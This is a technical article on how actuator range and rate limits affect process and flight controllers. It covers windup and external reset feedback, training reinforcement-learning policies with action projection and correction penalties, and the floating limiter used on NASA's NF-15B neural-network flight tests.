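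Columns that make two very pure products are especially sensitive to this balance. In the model, the strongest combination of moves changes the compositions 141.7 times as much as the weakest. Making both products purer takes large moves in the weak combination, and even a modest mismatch between them adds some of the strong one. Skogestad and colleagues simulated a mismatch without limits, in which reflux changed 20% too much and boilup 20% too little. They asked a controller that relied on exact cancellation to raise the top composition by 1 unit and leave the bottom unchanged. Both compositions rose to about 6 units before settling. The clipped move in the table halves the boilup change, which is a larger error of the same kind.

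### Clipping, scaling or recalculating

Scaling multiplies all the moves by the same factor, chosen so that the most restricted one fits its limit. This preserves their direction, and in the column it still delivers half the intended improvement. However, one restricted MV slows all the others, including unrelated ones. If the boilup cannot move at all, scaling also stops the reflux. If an engineer leaves one MV under operator control, scaling disables the whole controller unless it ignores that MV.

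The last row of the table takes the boilup limit as given and recalculates the reflux to bring the two compositions as close as possible to the intended result. In this column the answer is almost the same as scaling. In other plants it can differ greatly, and clipping can be the best choice. For example, if each MV affects only its own CV, clipping one MV doesn't affect the other loop, while scaling slows that loop needlessly. In *Optimal directionality compensation in processes with input saturation non-linearities*, Soroush and Valluri identify a class of processes for which clipping gives the same result as their optimal compensator. Their compensator can follow any type of controller, including a neural network, but it needs a model of the process.

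Engineers can also choose MVs that make clipping harmless. Skogestad and colleagues analysed the same column with the top product flow as an MV instead of the reflux. Another loop then adjusts the reflux to keep the liquid level constant, and the controller can make both products purer with the boilup alone. If a limiter halves that move, the compositions change by +0.007 and −0.007, the same as with scaling. In their simulations, 20% errors in these two MVs no longer spoiled the control.

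Move limits can temporarily cause the same trouble, even when the range clamps leave room. If the controller asks for one more unit of both reflux and boilup, but reflux may change by 0.2 a minute and boilup by only 0.1, the column has received the full unit of reflux and half a unit of boilup after five minutes. The boilup catches up after ten. Only part of this disturbance would reach the products, because the model column takes 75 minutes to cover 63% of its response. An engineer could avoid the disturbance entirely by giving both MVs the same move limit.

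Scaling alone does not prevent windup. Horla (2007), in *Directional Change and Windup Phenomenon*, concludes that a controller can avoid a change of direction and still wind up. Scaled moves are smaller than the requested ones, so any integrator still needs to receive the applied values.

### The lag from a rate limit

A rate limit delays the output as well as shrinking it. Suppose the raw output is a sine wave of amplitude A and frequency ω. Its greatest speed is Aω, so a rate limit R binds only if R is below Aω. In *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems*, Marino and Sodja (2026) work out what happens as R/(Aω) falls. Just below 1, the applied output falls behind on the steepest part of the wave but catches up before the next peak or trough. Below 0.72, it no longer reaches amplitude A. Below 0.537, it never catches up and becomes a triangle wave,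 rising and falling at rate R.

The lag of the triangle wave follows from its geometry. Half a cycle lasts π/ω, in which time the applied output travels πR/ω from its lowest point to its highest. Its amplitude is half of that, πR/(2ω). It keeps rising after the request has passed its peak and turns only when the falling request meets it. If the request is then an angle φ past its peak, its value is A·cos φ, so

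φ = arccos(πR / 2Aω)

To find the gain, we compare the request with the sine wave of the same frequency contained in the triangle. That sine wave has 8/π² of the triangle's amplitude, which gives

gain = 4R / (πAω)

Klyde and Mitchell derive both formulas in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, a paper on aircraft that rate limits helped to destabilise. For a limit of 1% per second and a frequency of 0.5 rad/s, or about 13 seconds per cycle, the results are:

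| Amplitude of the request | R/(Aω) | Lag | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0° | 1 |
| 4% | 0.5 | 38° | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 72° | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 81° | 0.13 |

At an amplitude of 10%, the applied output swings by only about 3% each way and arrives 2.5 seconds late. At amplitudes of 2% or less, the limiter has no effect.

### Why the lag sustains oscillation

When corrections in a feedback loop arrive half a cycle late (a lag of 180°), they push the CV in the direction it is already moving, and an oscillation can sustain itself or grow.

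Suppose a tank's level controller has an integral time (K_p/K_i) of 4 seconds, and the loop tends to swing at 0.5 rad/s. At this frequency, the level lags the flow by 90° and the PI controller adds 27° of lag. When the request swings by 4%, the rate limit adds another 38°, for a total of 155°, and the swings die out. When it swings by 10%, the total is 188°, and if the loop's gain is high enough, the swings grow, which makes the rate limit add even more lag.

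The limiter's lower gain calms some loops. It may not help in a level loop, because a lower gain slows the oscillation, and the integral term's lag is larger at lower frequencies. Klyde and Mitchell also regard the added lag as the dominant effect of a rate limit.

Shinskey demonstrates the danger in a simulated level loop whose integral time is half the time the valve takes to open fully. The loop handles a 10% load change well, but a 17% change causes an oscillation that grows until an operator intervenes. The problem doesn't show in ordinary operation because the valve can easily follow small changes in the controller's output.

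Something similar happened during the start-up of a nuclear power plant. The plant controlled its reactor's water level by varying the speed of up to three feedwater pumps, and engineers had set the flow controller's integral time to 0.18 minutes to match how fast they expected the pumps to respond. With one pump running, control was acceptable until a disturbance set off a growing oscillation. According to the records, the pump speed changed much more slowly than expected, and the loop needed an integral time of 1.6 minutes, about nine times as long, to become stable. The problem disappeared with more than one pump running, so a test in that condition would have missed it.

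The slow element can also be an inner loop or a rate limit on its setpoint. McMillan and Vegas, in *Use External Reset Feedback for Cascade Control and Slow Final Control Elements*, describe loops that pass every tuning test with small changes but start oscillating after a large upset, though the oscillation usually dies away eventually. This is a risk for a new controller under tight limits. A rate limit R starts to bind on swings of frequency ω when their amplitude reaches R/ω, so halving the limit halves the size of the swings that can trigger the problem. A limit meant to protect against a faulty controller may therefore cause oscillation even when the controller is sound.

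Engineers can use the pattern of an oscillation to help find its cause. A sticking valve can also keep a loop cycling, but Control Global's *Reader feedback* (2021) describes those cycles as constant in amplitude and persistent for as long as the PID is in automatic. An oscillation that begins only after a large disturbance is more likely to come from a rate limit.

### External reset feedback

External reset feedback deals with both windup and this kind of oscillation by tying the integral term to what the plant has actually received. The controller calculates

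r = K_p·e + b

where b gradually follows the applied output u:

T_I · db/dt = u − b

T_I is the integral time. As long as u equals r, this is an ordinary PI controller. b rises whenever u is above it, which has the same effect as adding up the error. If a clamp holds u at 182 °C, b settles at 182 °C. The raw output r then exceeds the clamp only by K_p·e, and it drops below the clamp as soon as the error changes sign.

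For a clamp, this is the same calculation as back-calculation with ρ = 1/T_I. In the reactor example, T_I is 5 minutes, so ρ is 0.2, as before, and the raw output again levels off at 183 °C.

With a slow valve, u must be the valve's measured position. The integral term then can't run ahead of the valve, however slow the valve is. When Shinskey repeated both disturbances in his simulation with this connection, the growing oscillation did not develop. Engineers could instead lengthen the integral time until the loop survives the largest conceivable disturbance, but this makes the controller slower in normal operation to guard against a rare event, and it may still fail if they underestimate the disturbance.

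When the controller sets the setpoint of an inner loop, the value to return is that loop's measured variable, which in the reactor is the actual temperature, not the temperature setpoint. If an operator puts the inner loop in manual, the outer controller's integral term settles at the current temperature and can resume from there. Shinskey describes tests of this arrangement on a polymerisation reactor, where one set of controller settings worked while the vessel's thermal time constant varied by a factor of four.

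For external reset, McMillan and Vegas advise that the returned measurement should update at least twice as fast as the controller runs, which rules out some of the slower signals from digital valves. The inner loop needs its own integral action, because any lasting difference between its setpoint and its measurement causes a lasting error in the outer loop. If other calculations lie between the controller and the valve, the feedback path has to reverse them. A controller without this form of integral term can't use external reset.

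With external-reset feedback, engineers can change rate limits without retuning the controller, which suits a new controller whose limits will change several times. Automation World's *External-Reset Feedback* adds that they can set different limits for upward and downward moves, for instance to let a controller approach a dangerous condition slowly but retreat from it quickly.

MPC has a near equivalent. In a 2013 magazine series also called *Model Predictive Control*, the consultant Mark Darby recommends that an MPC that moves a valve directly use the valve's measured position to correct its predictions, so that a blocked move does not look like a model error.

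### Range and rate limits together

Most simple remedies for windup were designed for range limits. Sarhadi tests whether they can also handle a rate limit, using a simulated underwater vehicle whose rudder can turn by at most 20° to either side and at most 30° per second. He modifies two common controllers by feeding back the difference between the rudder command and its actual position. The first has no integrator:

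r = K_p·e − K_d·(rate of turn) − K_aw·(r − u)

The second controller has an integrator and subtracts the same difference from the integrator's input. Both use K_aw = 4, the only added setting. These two controllers and an MPC all became unstable in a demanding series of heading changes when they ran without their methods for handling the limits. With those methods, all three followed the changes about equally well. The MPC moved the rudder less and tolerated longer delays, while the simpler controllers tolerated larger errors in the loop's gain.

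The result is encouraging for learned controllers because the correction needs only the command and the actual position, not a model of the vehicle. But it comes from one simulated vehicle with a single MV. A similar correction for a column with coupled MVs would also have to preserve the direction of their combined move.

A memoryless policy is still affected by the lag from a rate limit, because the lag arises between the policy and the plant. If the policy trained in a simulator without the limit, it has learned actions that suit an immediate response. Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026) report in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* that RL methods without a plant model are more sensitive than expected to delays of this sort. Engineers had to make the controller much less aggressive to keep the loop stable, even when the lag missing from training was short.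 Those lags had a fixed time constant, whereas the lag from a rate limit grows with the size of the move, so trials with small moves may not show how the policy will behave in a large upset.

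## Simulation experiments on training with and without the limits

Engineers usually train an RL policy in a simulator before running it on a plant, and they have to decide how to handle the plant's limits during training. They can leave the limits out and add a limiter when the policy goes into service. They can put the limiter in the simulated plant, so that it affects every result the policy learns from. Or they can make the limiter the last step of the policy itself, so that the training algorithm accounts for it when adjusting the network.

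### Adding the limits after training

Training without limits is the simplest choice, and the same policy can later run under any limits. But the policy learns what to do when every request takes full effect. In operation, the limiter replaces each forbidden request with the nearest permitted one, and in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) point out that the closest action is not necessarily the best. Suppose the reactor policy can change both the temperature setpoint and the feed rate. If it trains with the 182 °C clamp, it can learn to cut the feed when 182 °C is not hot enough. If it trains without the clamp, it has no reason to learn this, because more heat always solved the problem during training.

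A move limit also changes when a policy should act. Suppose an upstream analyser gives ten minutes' warning of a feed that needs a setpoint 2 °C higher. Without a move limit, the best policy waits for the feed to arrive and then raises the setpoint in one step. If an engineer adds a limit of 0.2 °C per minute afterwards, the policy still waits, and the setpoint takes ten minutes to catch up. The shortfall, summed minute by minute, is 9 degree-minutes. A policy trained with the limit could start five minutes early and reduce the total error to 5 degree-minutes, partly too hot and partly too cold. The limiter can't start the move early itself, because it only acts on requests the policy has already made.

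### The last applied output as an input

A policy whose output is subject to a move limit needs the last applied output as an input, because RL algorithms assume that the current state and chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next.

Suppose the reactor's analyser shows a purity of 94.6% on two occasions, and the policy requests 182 °C both times. On the first occasion the setpoint is at 180 °C, so the limiter applies 180.2 °C. On the second it is at 181.5 °C, so the limiter applies 181.7 °C. If purity is the policy's only input, the same action in the same apparent state has different effects, and training can only fit their average.

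Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control*, propose a state that would cover this case. It contains the present and past values of the CV, the past actions and the distance from the setpoint. For a move limit, the past actions must be the applied ones. (In their simulations of a paper machine and a distillation column, which have no move limit, they used a shorter state without past actions.)

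If the policy outputs changes in the setpoint, the move limit becomes a fixed clamp of ±Δ on its output, which is much easier to build in. In one version of the shuttle guidance in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, the policy similarly chooses how fast two flight angles change, within fixed bounds. A process controller of this kind would still need the last applied output as an input, because the same change has a different effect near the end of the range clamp than in the middle.

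### Limiter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare the two ways of including the limits in training. Their limiter, which they call a safeguard, uses action projection. For a raw output r in state x, it applies

Φ(x, r) = the permitted u that minimises ½‖u − r‖²

If the permitted set is a separate range for each MV, this is the same as clipping each MV to its range. The permitted set can also depend on the state, so the formula covers a move limit if the state includes the last applied output.

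The training algorithms studied have two parts: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, a second network that estimates the total future reward. Whether the safeguard is in the environment or in the policy matters only for algorithms whose critic estimates this reward for each action in each state, and whose training shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. With the safeguard in the environment, the critic learns the value of raw outputs, and must learn the safeguard's effect from the data. With the safeguard in the policy, the critic learns the value of applied outputs, and the algorithm computes how a small change in the raw output would alter the applied one.

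Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both arrangements. Their main assumption is that the set of permitted outputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members, so each raw output has a single nearest permitted output. In both arrangements, the state leads to a raw output, the raw output to an applied one, and the applied output to the next state and reward. The arrangements differ only in whether the step from raw to applied output counts as part of the plant or part of the policy. Every policy in one arrangement therefore has a counterpart in the other that applies the same outputs and earns the same reward.

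The proof doesn't cover how easily training finds the best policy, and training rarely finds it in problems with continuous states and actions. Even then, the choice between the two arrangements makes no difference for some algorithms. A2C, one of the two algorithms in the study, picks each action at random around an average and uses a critic that rates only states. Starting from the same network, it makes identical updates in both arrangements. The other algorithm, TD3, trains a policy that always gives the same action in the same state, and its critic rates individual actions. TD3 learns differently in the two arrangements because action aliasing affects them in different ways.

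### Aliasing on a single clamp

In this example, the reactor's temperature setpoint can range from 178 to 182 °C, and the reward for an applied setpoint u in the present state is −(u − 181)². The best setpoint is therefore 181 °C, which is inside the range. The slope in the table is the change in reward for a small increase in the raw output. The last two columns subtract a penalty of half the squared distance between the raw and applied outputs.

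| Raw output (°C) | Applied output (°C) | Reward | Slope | Reward with penalty | Slope with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 180 | −1 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| 181.5 | 181.5 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 183 | 182 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 184 | 182 | −1 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| 250 | 182 | −1 | 0 | −2,313 | −68 |

Without the penalty, every request above 182 °C earns the same reward. A policy that starts at 184 °C therefore receives no reward signal favoring a lower request, although the best setpoint is only 1 °C below the clamp.

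If the limiter is in the environment, a perfect critic reproduces this plateau, where the slope is zero. If the limiter is in the policy, the critic receives the applied value of 182 °C and correctly estimates a slope of −2. But the algorithm multiplies this slope by the limiter's sensitivity, which is 1 inside the range and 0 beyond it, so the product beyond the range is also zero.

A real critic is only an approximation, so its plateau usually slopes a little, and that slope may happen to move the policy back into the range. But the limiter's sensitivity is exactly zero, however well the critic has learned. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more harm when the limiter is in the policy.

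With several MVs, aliasing removes only part of the information. If one MV is beyond its clamp, training can still improve the others. At a corner, where two MVs are beyond their clamps, aliasing removes the information about both. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated quadrotor drone held in one fixed state. They fit a critic to random actions and then update a policy's action 50 times. Without the safeguard, the action reaches the best point, which is in the permitted set. With the safeguard in the environment, the action never enters the permitted set, and its projection onto that set would still miss the best point. With the safeguard in the policy, the action also misses the best point, because the updates do not improve it in the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

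Aliasing is less of a problem when the best permitted action lies on the limit. If the reactor ran best at 184 °C, the limit would reduce every request above 182 °C to 182 °C, the best permitted setpoint. Aliasing would not worsen the plant's performance in that state, though the size of the request would be more or less arbitrary.

### Penalties for corrections

The usual remedy charges the policy for every correction the limiter makes. Markgraf and colleagues use

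h = w·‖r − u‖²

where w sets how heavily a correction counts. When the limiter is in the environment, they subtract h from the reward. The table shows the result for w = 0.5: the plateau becomes a slope that leads back to the clamp. The slope fades to zero at 182 °C, so in this one-step example the penalty alone brings the request only as far as the edge. A learned critic tends to round off the corner there, which can carry the request inside the range, where the ordinary reward leads it on to 181 °C.

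Subtracting the penalty h from the reward doesn't help when the limiter is in the policy, because the limiter's sensitivity still multiplies the critic's slope by zero. Earlier researchers instead added h directly to the actor's loss. This per-sample term reflects only the present correction and can push a request no further than the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates the total future penalties for a raw output. Its slope does not pass through the limiter, and it can also steer the policy away from states in which the limiter will soon have to act.

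### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tried all these versions on four simulated tasks:

- A pendulum has to stay balanced upright.
- A quadrotor has to hold its position despite random disturbances.
- A point-like robot, the "seeker", has to take the shortest path to a goal around three obstacles.
- An energy system has to set the power of a building's battery and heat pump, keeping the indoor temperature near its target at a low electricity cost.

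The safeguards do more than clamp actions to a range. In the energy task, for example, the safeguard permits only actions that keep the indoor temperature between 18 and 24 °C and the battery within its capacity. The researchers trained seven policies for each setting and tested each policy with ten random seeds. They tried w = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives the mean returns (total rewards) for TD3. For remedies that use w, it shows the result with the best value. Returns closer to zero are better.

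| Task | In the environment, no penalty | In the environment, with penalty | In the policy, no remedy | In the policy, best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 (penalty critic) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 (penalty critic) |
| Seeker | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 (per-sample loss) |
| Energy system | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 (penalty critic) |

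Consistent with the theory, putting the safeguard in the policy without remedies gave clearly worse results on every task but the pendulum, partly because some training runs never converged. With a remedy, the same arrangement did best on three tasks and about as well as the alternative on the quadrotor. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of around 20 for most of the seeker results. Choosing the best of four weights after the test also somewhat inflates the results for the remedies.

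The penalty in the environment is less dependable than its popularity suggests. On the pendulum and the energy system, it lowered TD3's average return at all four weights. On the seeker task, it helped slightly at w = 0.1 and 0.5, but at w = 2 the return fell from −34.2 to −48.1. The seeker's best path runs close to the obstacles, so a policy that stays away from the limit takes a longer route. Process plants often have the same problem because, as Qin and Badgwell noted, their most profitable operating point tends to lie on a limit.

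A2C's return on the pendulum depended heavily on the penalty weight. Without a penalty, A2C failed badly, with a return of −177. A weight of 0.5 raised the return to −25, but a weight of 2 raised it only to −156. The per-sample loss, applied to the policy's average action, gave returns of about −7 to −8 at every weight.

Building the safeguard into the policy also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, because the algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem and differentiate its solution at every update. Simple clamps should need far less, since the derivative of a clamp's output with respect to its input is always 1 or 0.

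Markgraf and colleagues also describe two related experiments. Kasaura and colleagues (2023) benchmarked basic and improved versions of both arrangements on robot-control tasks, using policies like TD3's and limits that did not depend on the state. Bejarano and colleagues (2025) flew real quadrotors and confirmed an earlier finding that penalties proportional to the correction often work better than constant penalties or none. The pendulum and energy results for TD3 are exceptions.

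Markgraf and colleagues trained every policy they compare with the safeguard in place, so their results don't show how much performance a policy loses when it is trained without limits and clamped afterwards. None of their four tasks limits how far an action may change from one step to the next. The case against adding a move limit to a process controller trained without limits rests mainly on reasoning like the feed example above, supported by the sensitivity to unmodelled lags that Svedlund and colleagues found.

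### Action windup

*Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, from Sandia National Laboratories, uses the term "action windup" for the drift past a limit that random exploration can cause during training. The study trains a policy to guide a space shuttle gliding back from orbit. The main aim is to reach as high a latitude as possible while still arriving at the right height, speed and angle.

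The policy outputs an average μ and a spread σ for each action, and the algorithm draws the action from a bell curve with these values. Suppose actions at the upper limit earn good rewards. Draws beyond the limit have the same effect as the limit itself, so they earn good rewards too, and training raises μ to make them more likely, even after μ has passed the limit. When μ is one σ beyond the limit, 16% of the draws still fall inside the range, but at three σ only about 0.1% do. The policy then tries almost no permitted actions other than the limit itself, so it has little chance of discovering that a lower action would now be better.

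The study reports drawbacks to several obvious fixes. Using the clipped action in the update, as if the policy had chosen it, biases the estimated direction of improvement. Many developers pass the action through a squashing function such as tanh, whose output rises smoothly and stays between −1 and 1, but its input can still grow without bound. The slope of tanh is 0.07 at an input of 2 and about 0.0002 at 5, so at large inputs the slope is nearly zero, where clipping would make it exactly zero. The Beta distribution, which has built-in ends, avoids the drift but can reliably produce values near a limit only if it loses almost all its randomness.

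The study instead adds a term to the loss that training minimises. With actions scaled to run from −1 to 1, the term is

c · average of Σ max(|μ| − 0.9, 0)²

The sum runs over the action's components, and the average over a batch of training data. The term is zero while each μ stays within ±0.9 and grows quickly beyond that. The algorithm automatically doubles c when the average rises above 1.5 times a target of 0.01 and halves c when the average falls below the target divided by 1.5. The policy can still use the limit when needed, but it is penalized for going far past it. Because the penalty starts at 0.9 instead of 1, it pushes μ back inside the range, whereas the per-sample loss stops pushing at the boundary.

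| | With the term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude reached from the standard start | 29.96° | 24.72° |
| Average return over 1,000 random starts | 34.67 | 28.65 |
| Missed end conditions, out of 1,000 | 0 | 7 |

The return improved by 21%. A conventional optimiser that computed the whole flight in advance reached 32.19°. Without the term, μ drifted past the limit in several parts of the flight during training and stayed there. The table describes one trained policy of each kind, so some of the difference could be luck. Luck is less likely to be the whole explanation because a loss on the average action also turned a failed policy into a good one in the A2C pendulum experiments. It cut the safeguard's interventions there from 170 per test run to between 6 and 28, depending on the weight.

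### Gradient inversion at the bounds

An earlier remedy changes the update itself instead of adding a penalty. Spielberg and colleagues use it to keep the actions of simulated process controllers within bounds. When the critic's slope favours a higher action a, in a range from L to H, they multiply the slope by

(H − a) / (H − L)

When the slope favours a lower action, the method multiplies it by (a − L)/(H − L). With the reactor's range of 178 to 182 °C, the upward factor is 0.5 at 180 °C, 0.25 at 181 °C and zero at 182 °C. At 183 °C it is −0.25, which turns an upward push into a downward one. Even if the critic's slope always favours more heat, the action settles at 182 °C instead of drifting beyond it. If the slope reverses, the action can come down at once.

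Unlike the correction penalties, this method has no weight to tune. But it only corrects the direction of the critic's gradient, so it would have no effect on a perfectly flat plateau, where that gradient is zero. It also needs bounds that are fixed or that the algorithm can compute for each state. The algorithm could compute the bounds for a move limit if the state includes the last applied output.

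Gradient inversion shapes what the network learns but does not clamp its output, so a plant would still need a limiter after the network. Spielberg and colleagues trained a controller for the simulated paper machine with steam flows between 0 and 100 m³/h. In a later test with targets outside the training range, the controller raised the steam flow above 100 m³/h to reach the highest target.

### Policies that depend on their limits

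Training inside limits can cause the opposite problem if an engineer later widens them. Spielberg and colleagues observe that tight limits on the actions generally make a controller learn faster. But the policy learns nothing about actions outside those limits, and its requests there are almost arbitrary because of aliasing.

In the clamp example, one policy outputs 184 °C and another 250 °C. Both earned a reward of −1 in training because the upper limit of 182 °C held them near the best setpoint. If an engineer raises the limit to 186 °C, the first policy's setpoint rises to 184 °C and its reward falls to −9, while the second's setpoint rises to 186 °C and its reward falls to −25. The rewards stay lower at least until the policies have trained with the new limit.

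Move limits can hide a similar dependence. Suppose a policy trained under a limit of 0.2 °C per minute outputs a change of several degrees whenever the purity is slightly off. With the limiter in place, the policy acts like a switch that moves the setpoint up or down by 0.2 °C. If an engineer widens the limit to 1 °C per minute, every step becomes five times as large. This affects the feedback loop much like multiplying the controller's gain by five, which can turn a small, harmless cycle into a large one.

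Markgraf and colleagues counted the safeguard's interventions during testing, which gives a rough measure of how much a policy depends on it. On the quadrotor task, TD3 policies trained with the safeguard in the environment and no penalty triggered 194 interventions per test run. No policy on this task averaged more than 200, which suggests that the safeguard was replacing the action at almost every step. The raw outputs of such a policy hardly ever reach the simulated quadrotor, so its returns are poor evidence of how it would fly without the safeguard.

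Penalties can reduce the dependence, but the effect on performance varies:

| Task and algorithm | Weight w | Interventions without and with penalty | Return without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, TD3 | 2 | 194 → 46 | −49.4 → −42.8 |
| Energy system, A2C | 2 | 17.5 → 2.2 | −14.1 → −13.4 |
| Energy system, TD3 | 1 | 17.2 → 0 | −16.1 → −23.1 |
| Seeker, A2C | 1 | 57 → 100 | −19.5 → −50.2 |

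With the penalty, the quadrotor policy relied far less on the safeguard and performed better. The TD3 policies for the energy system stopped triggering the safeguard but earned less. On the seeker task, the safeguard had to intervene more often than before. A developer therefore needs to count the corrections, because a policy trained with a penalty may not have learned to stay within its limits.

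A policy that never triggers the limiter would behave the same way under wider limits, provided it encountered the same situations and the limits were not among its inputs. It is therefore a better candidate for wider limits than a policy that constantly triggers the limiter, though a rare disturbance could still produce a request that did not occur in the tests.

The paper-machine controller reached its target using steam flows it had never tried in training, which is encouraging, but the task made extrapolation easy. The simulated machine is linear, and in steady state each extra m³/h of steam changes the moisture reading by 0.125 points. The highest training target, 10, needs a flow of only 80 m³/h, so the controller could hold every training target without relying on the upper bound. A policy that operated at a limit throughout training, on a plant whose response changes beyond that limit,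 has had no practice at holding targets without it.

Developers can retrain the policy in the simulator under the wider limits before an engineer changes them on the plant. They could also vary the limits between training runs and give the policy the current limits as inputs, so that it learns to use whatever range they allow. Markgraf and colleagues tested their policies only with the safeguard in place, so their results do not show how well either approach would prepare a policy for wider limits.

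## Flight tests of a limited neural network on NASA's F-15

In 2006, NASA flew a neural network that kept learning in flight, unlike the policies in these simulations, which finished learning before the tests began. It flew on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter, as part of the Intelligent Flight Control System project, which aimed to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. Ground tests could not cover every command the network might learn to produce, so the engineers limited its commands before they reached the control surfaces.

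### The network and its fallback

The NF-15B has no mechanical link between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. Four redundant computer channels calculate the surface positions, and each channel holds a conventional control law and a research one. The research law converts the stick movement into a desired angular acceleration, then uses a simplified model of the aircraft to find the surface positions that should produce it. A PID controller corrects for errors in the model, and the neural network adds its own correction to the pitch, roll and yaw commands.

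Each of the network's corrections is a weighted sum of inputs such as the pilot's command and the tracking error. Learning changes the weights 80 times a second, according to

dW/dt = −G·(E·B + L·|E|·W)

W is a weight, B is the input it multiplies, E is the error signal and G sets the speed of learning. The term with L pulls the weight back towards zero. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe two restrictions on this learning. Each weight has limits on its size, and a dead zone stops a weight from changing while its error signal is small. The engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw.

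The network ran on one separate processor with no backup. Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that this simplified the hardware and software but added risk. The failure they feared most was a hardover, a sudden full-scale command that persists and drives a control surface rapidly to one side. They therefore enforced the limits on the network's commands in the redundant flight computers, much as a plant can enforce limits in its DCS instead of in the new controller. When a safety monitor tripped, the aircraft returned to the conventional control law.

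The pilots added a requirement that a disengagement change the acceleration by at most 0.5 g sideways and 2 g in the normal direction, which is roughly vertical in level flight. Normal acceleration is already 1 g in level flight, so the peak could be no higher than 3 g.

### A threshold that acted too late

The first safety monitor compared the aircraft's angles, rates, accelerations, speed and altitude with fixed limits and disengaged the network if any of them went out of range. When Larson and colleagues simulated a pitch-up hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor never tripped because the lateral acceleration stayed below its limit, though the engineers judged that response unacceptable too.

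The monitor reacted too late because it measured the effect of the command. Acceleration builds up only after the surfaces have moved, so by 6 g the aircraft was already rotating, and it kept pitching up while the surfaces returned. A lower threshold would have triggered the monitor sooner, but the flight plan included turns at 3 g and 4 g, and a threshold low enough to protect the pilots would probably have interrupted those too.

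The engineers added a second monitor, the floating limiter, which restricts the network's command before it reaches the surfaces. In the same simulated pitch hardover, the limiter held the peak to about 2.3 g.

### How the floating limiter works

The limiter surrounds the network's command with a window whose centre follows the command at a restricted speed. If c is the network's command, m the centre of the window and D the distance from the centre to each bound, the applied command is

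u = clip(c, m − D, m + D)

The centre m always moves towards c, but never faster than a set drift rate. Inside the window, the command can change at any rate. If the command reaches a bound, it can only move at the drift rate, and a timer starts. The network also stops learning, which prevents a form of windup in which the weights keep growing while the limiter blocks their effect.

Two events disengage the network: the command stays on a bound for too long, or it crosses a fixed outer range. Larson and colleagues list these settings, with the drift rates for a tail surface frozen at its normal position:

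| Setting | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window size (deg/s²) | 200 | 52 | 0.10 |
| Outer range (deg/s²) | 775 | 300 | 0.2 |
| Drift rate before the failure (deg/s³) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Drift rate for 3 seconds after it (deg/s³) | 150 | 50 | 0.03 |
| Drift rate from then on (deg/s³) | 500 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Time on a bound before disengagement (s) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Suppose the pitch command is zero, the drift rate is 90 deg/s³ and the window size is the distance D. If a fault makes the command jump to 250 deg/s², the applied command jumps to 52 deg/s² and climbs to 61 deg/s² over the next tenth of a second. Then the limiter disengages the network. A jump to more than 300 deg/s² would disengage it immediately.

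An ordinary rate limit of 90 deg/s³ would restrict small, fast corrections more than the floating limiter does. At 3 rad/s, it would start to delay the command once the swings exceeded 30 deg/s², whereas the floating limiter passes swings of up to 52 deg/s² without lag. The floating limiter also can't hold the command at a bound for long, because the timer soon ends the trial. However, it can miss a slow fault. A command that climbs steadily at 80 deg/s³ never touches the moving bounds and reaches the outer range after almost four seconds.

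The same design would suit a process controller that must make small, quick corrections. In the reactor example, the temperature setpoint might move freely within 0.5 °C of a centre that drifts by at most 0.2 °C per minute. If the requested setpoint stayed at the limit of that range for ten minutes, the DCS would return control of the setpoint to the operators.

NASA's drift rates also varied with the type and size of the failure. The engineers wanted a tight limiter before the failure, when the network should have little to do, and a looser one afterwards, when it had to make large corrections. The flight computers could change the settings on time because they were simulating the failure. With real damage, they would not be given its timing, type or size, and one of the network's claimed advantages was that it did not need this information.

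The idea came from work at West Virginia University. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, describe a more elaborate monitor that calculated its variable bounds from signal statistics. They compared several levels of complexity in simulation and also developed a simplified scheme with the same three parts that NASA used: a floating limiter, a range limit and a persistence counter.

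### Hardovers in simulation

All the accelerations quoted for hardovers come from simulation. To decide which conditions were safe to fly, Larson and colleagues simulated demanding manoeuvres, including full rolls and 4 g turns, and repeated each one with the hardover starting half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If a predicted structural load exceeded 80% of the design limit, the team did not fly that condition unless further runs with recorded pilot inputs gave a lower load.

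One set of runs started in level flight with a frozen stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. The hardover produced a peak of 8.5 g without the limiter and about 2.5 g with it. When the simulated damage instead made the aircraft less stable, the peaks were 11 g without the limiter and 2.5 g with it. Some of the predicted loads on the forward fuselage in the 11 g case were more than twice the design limit.

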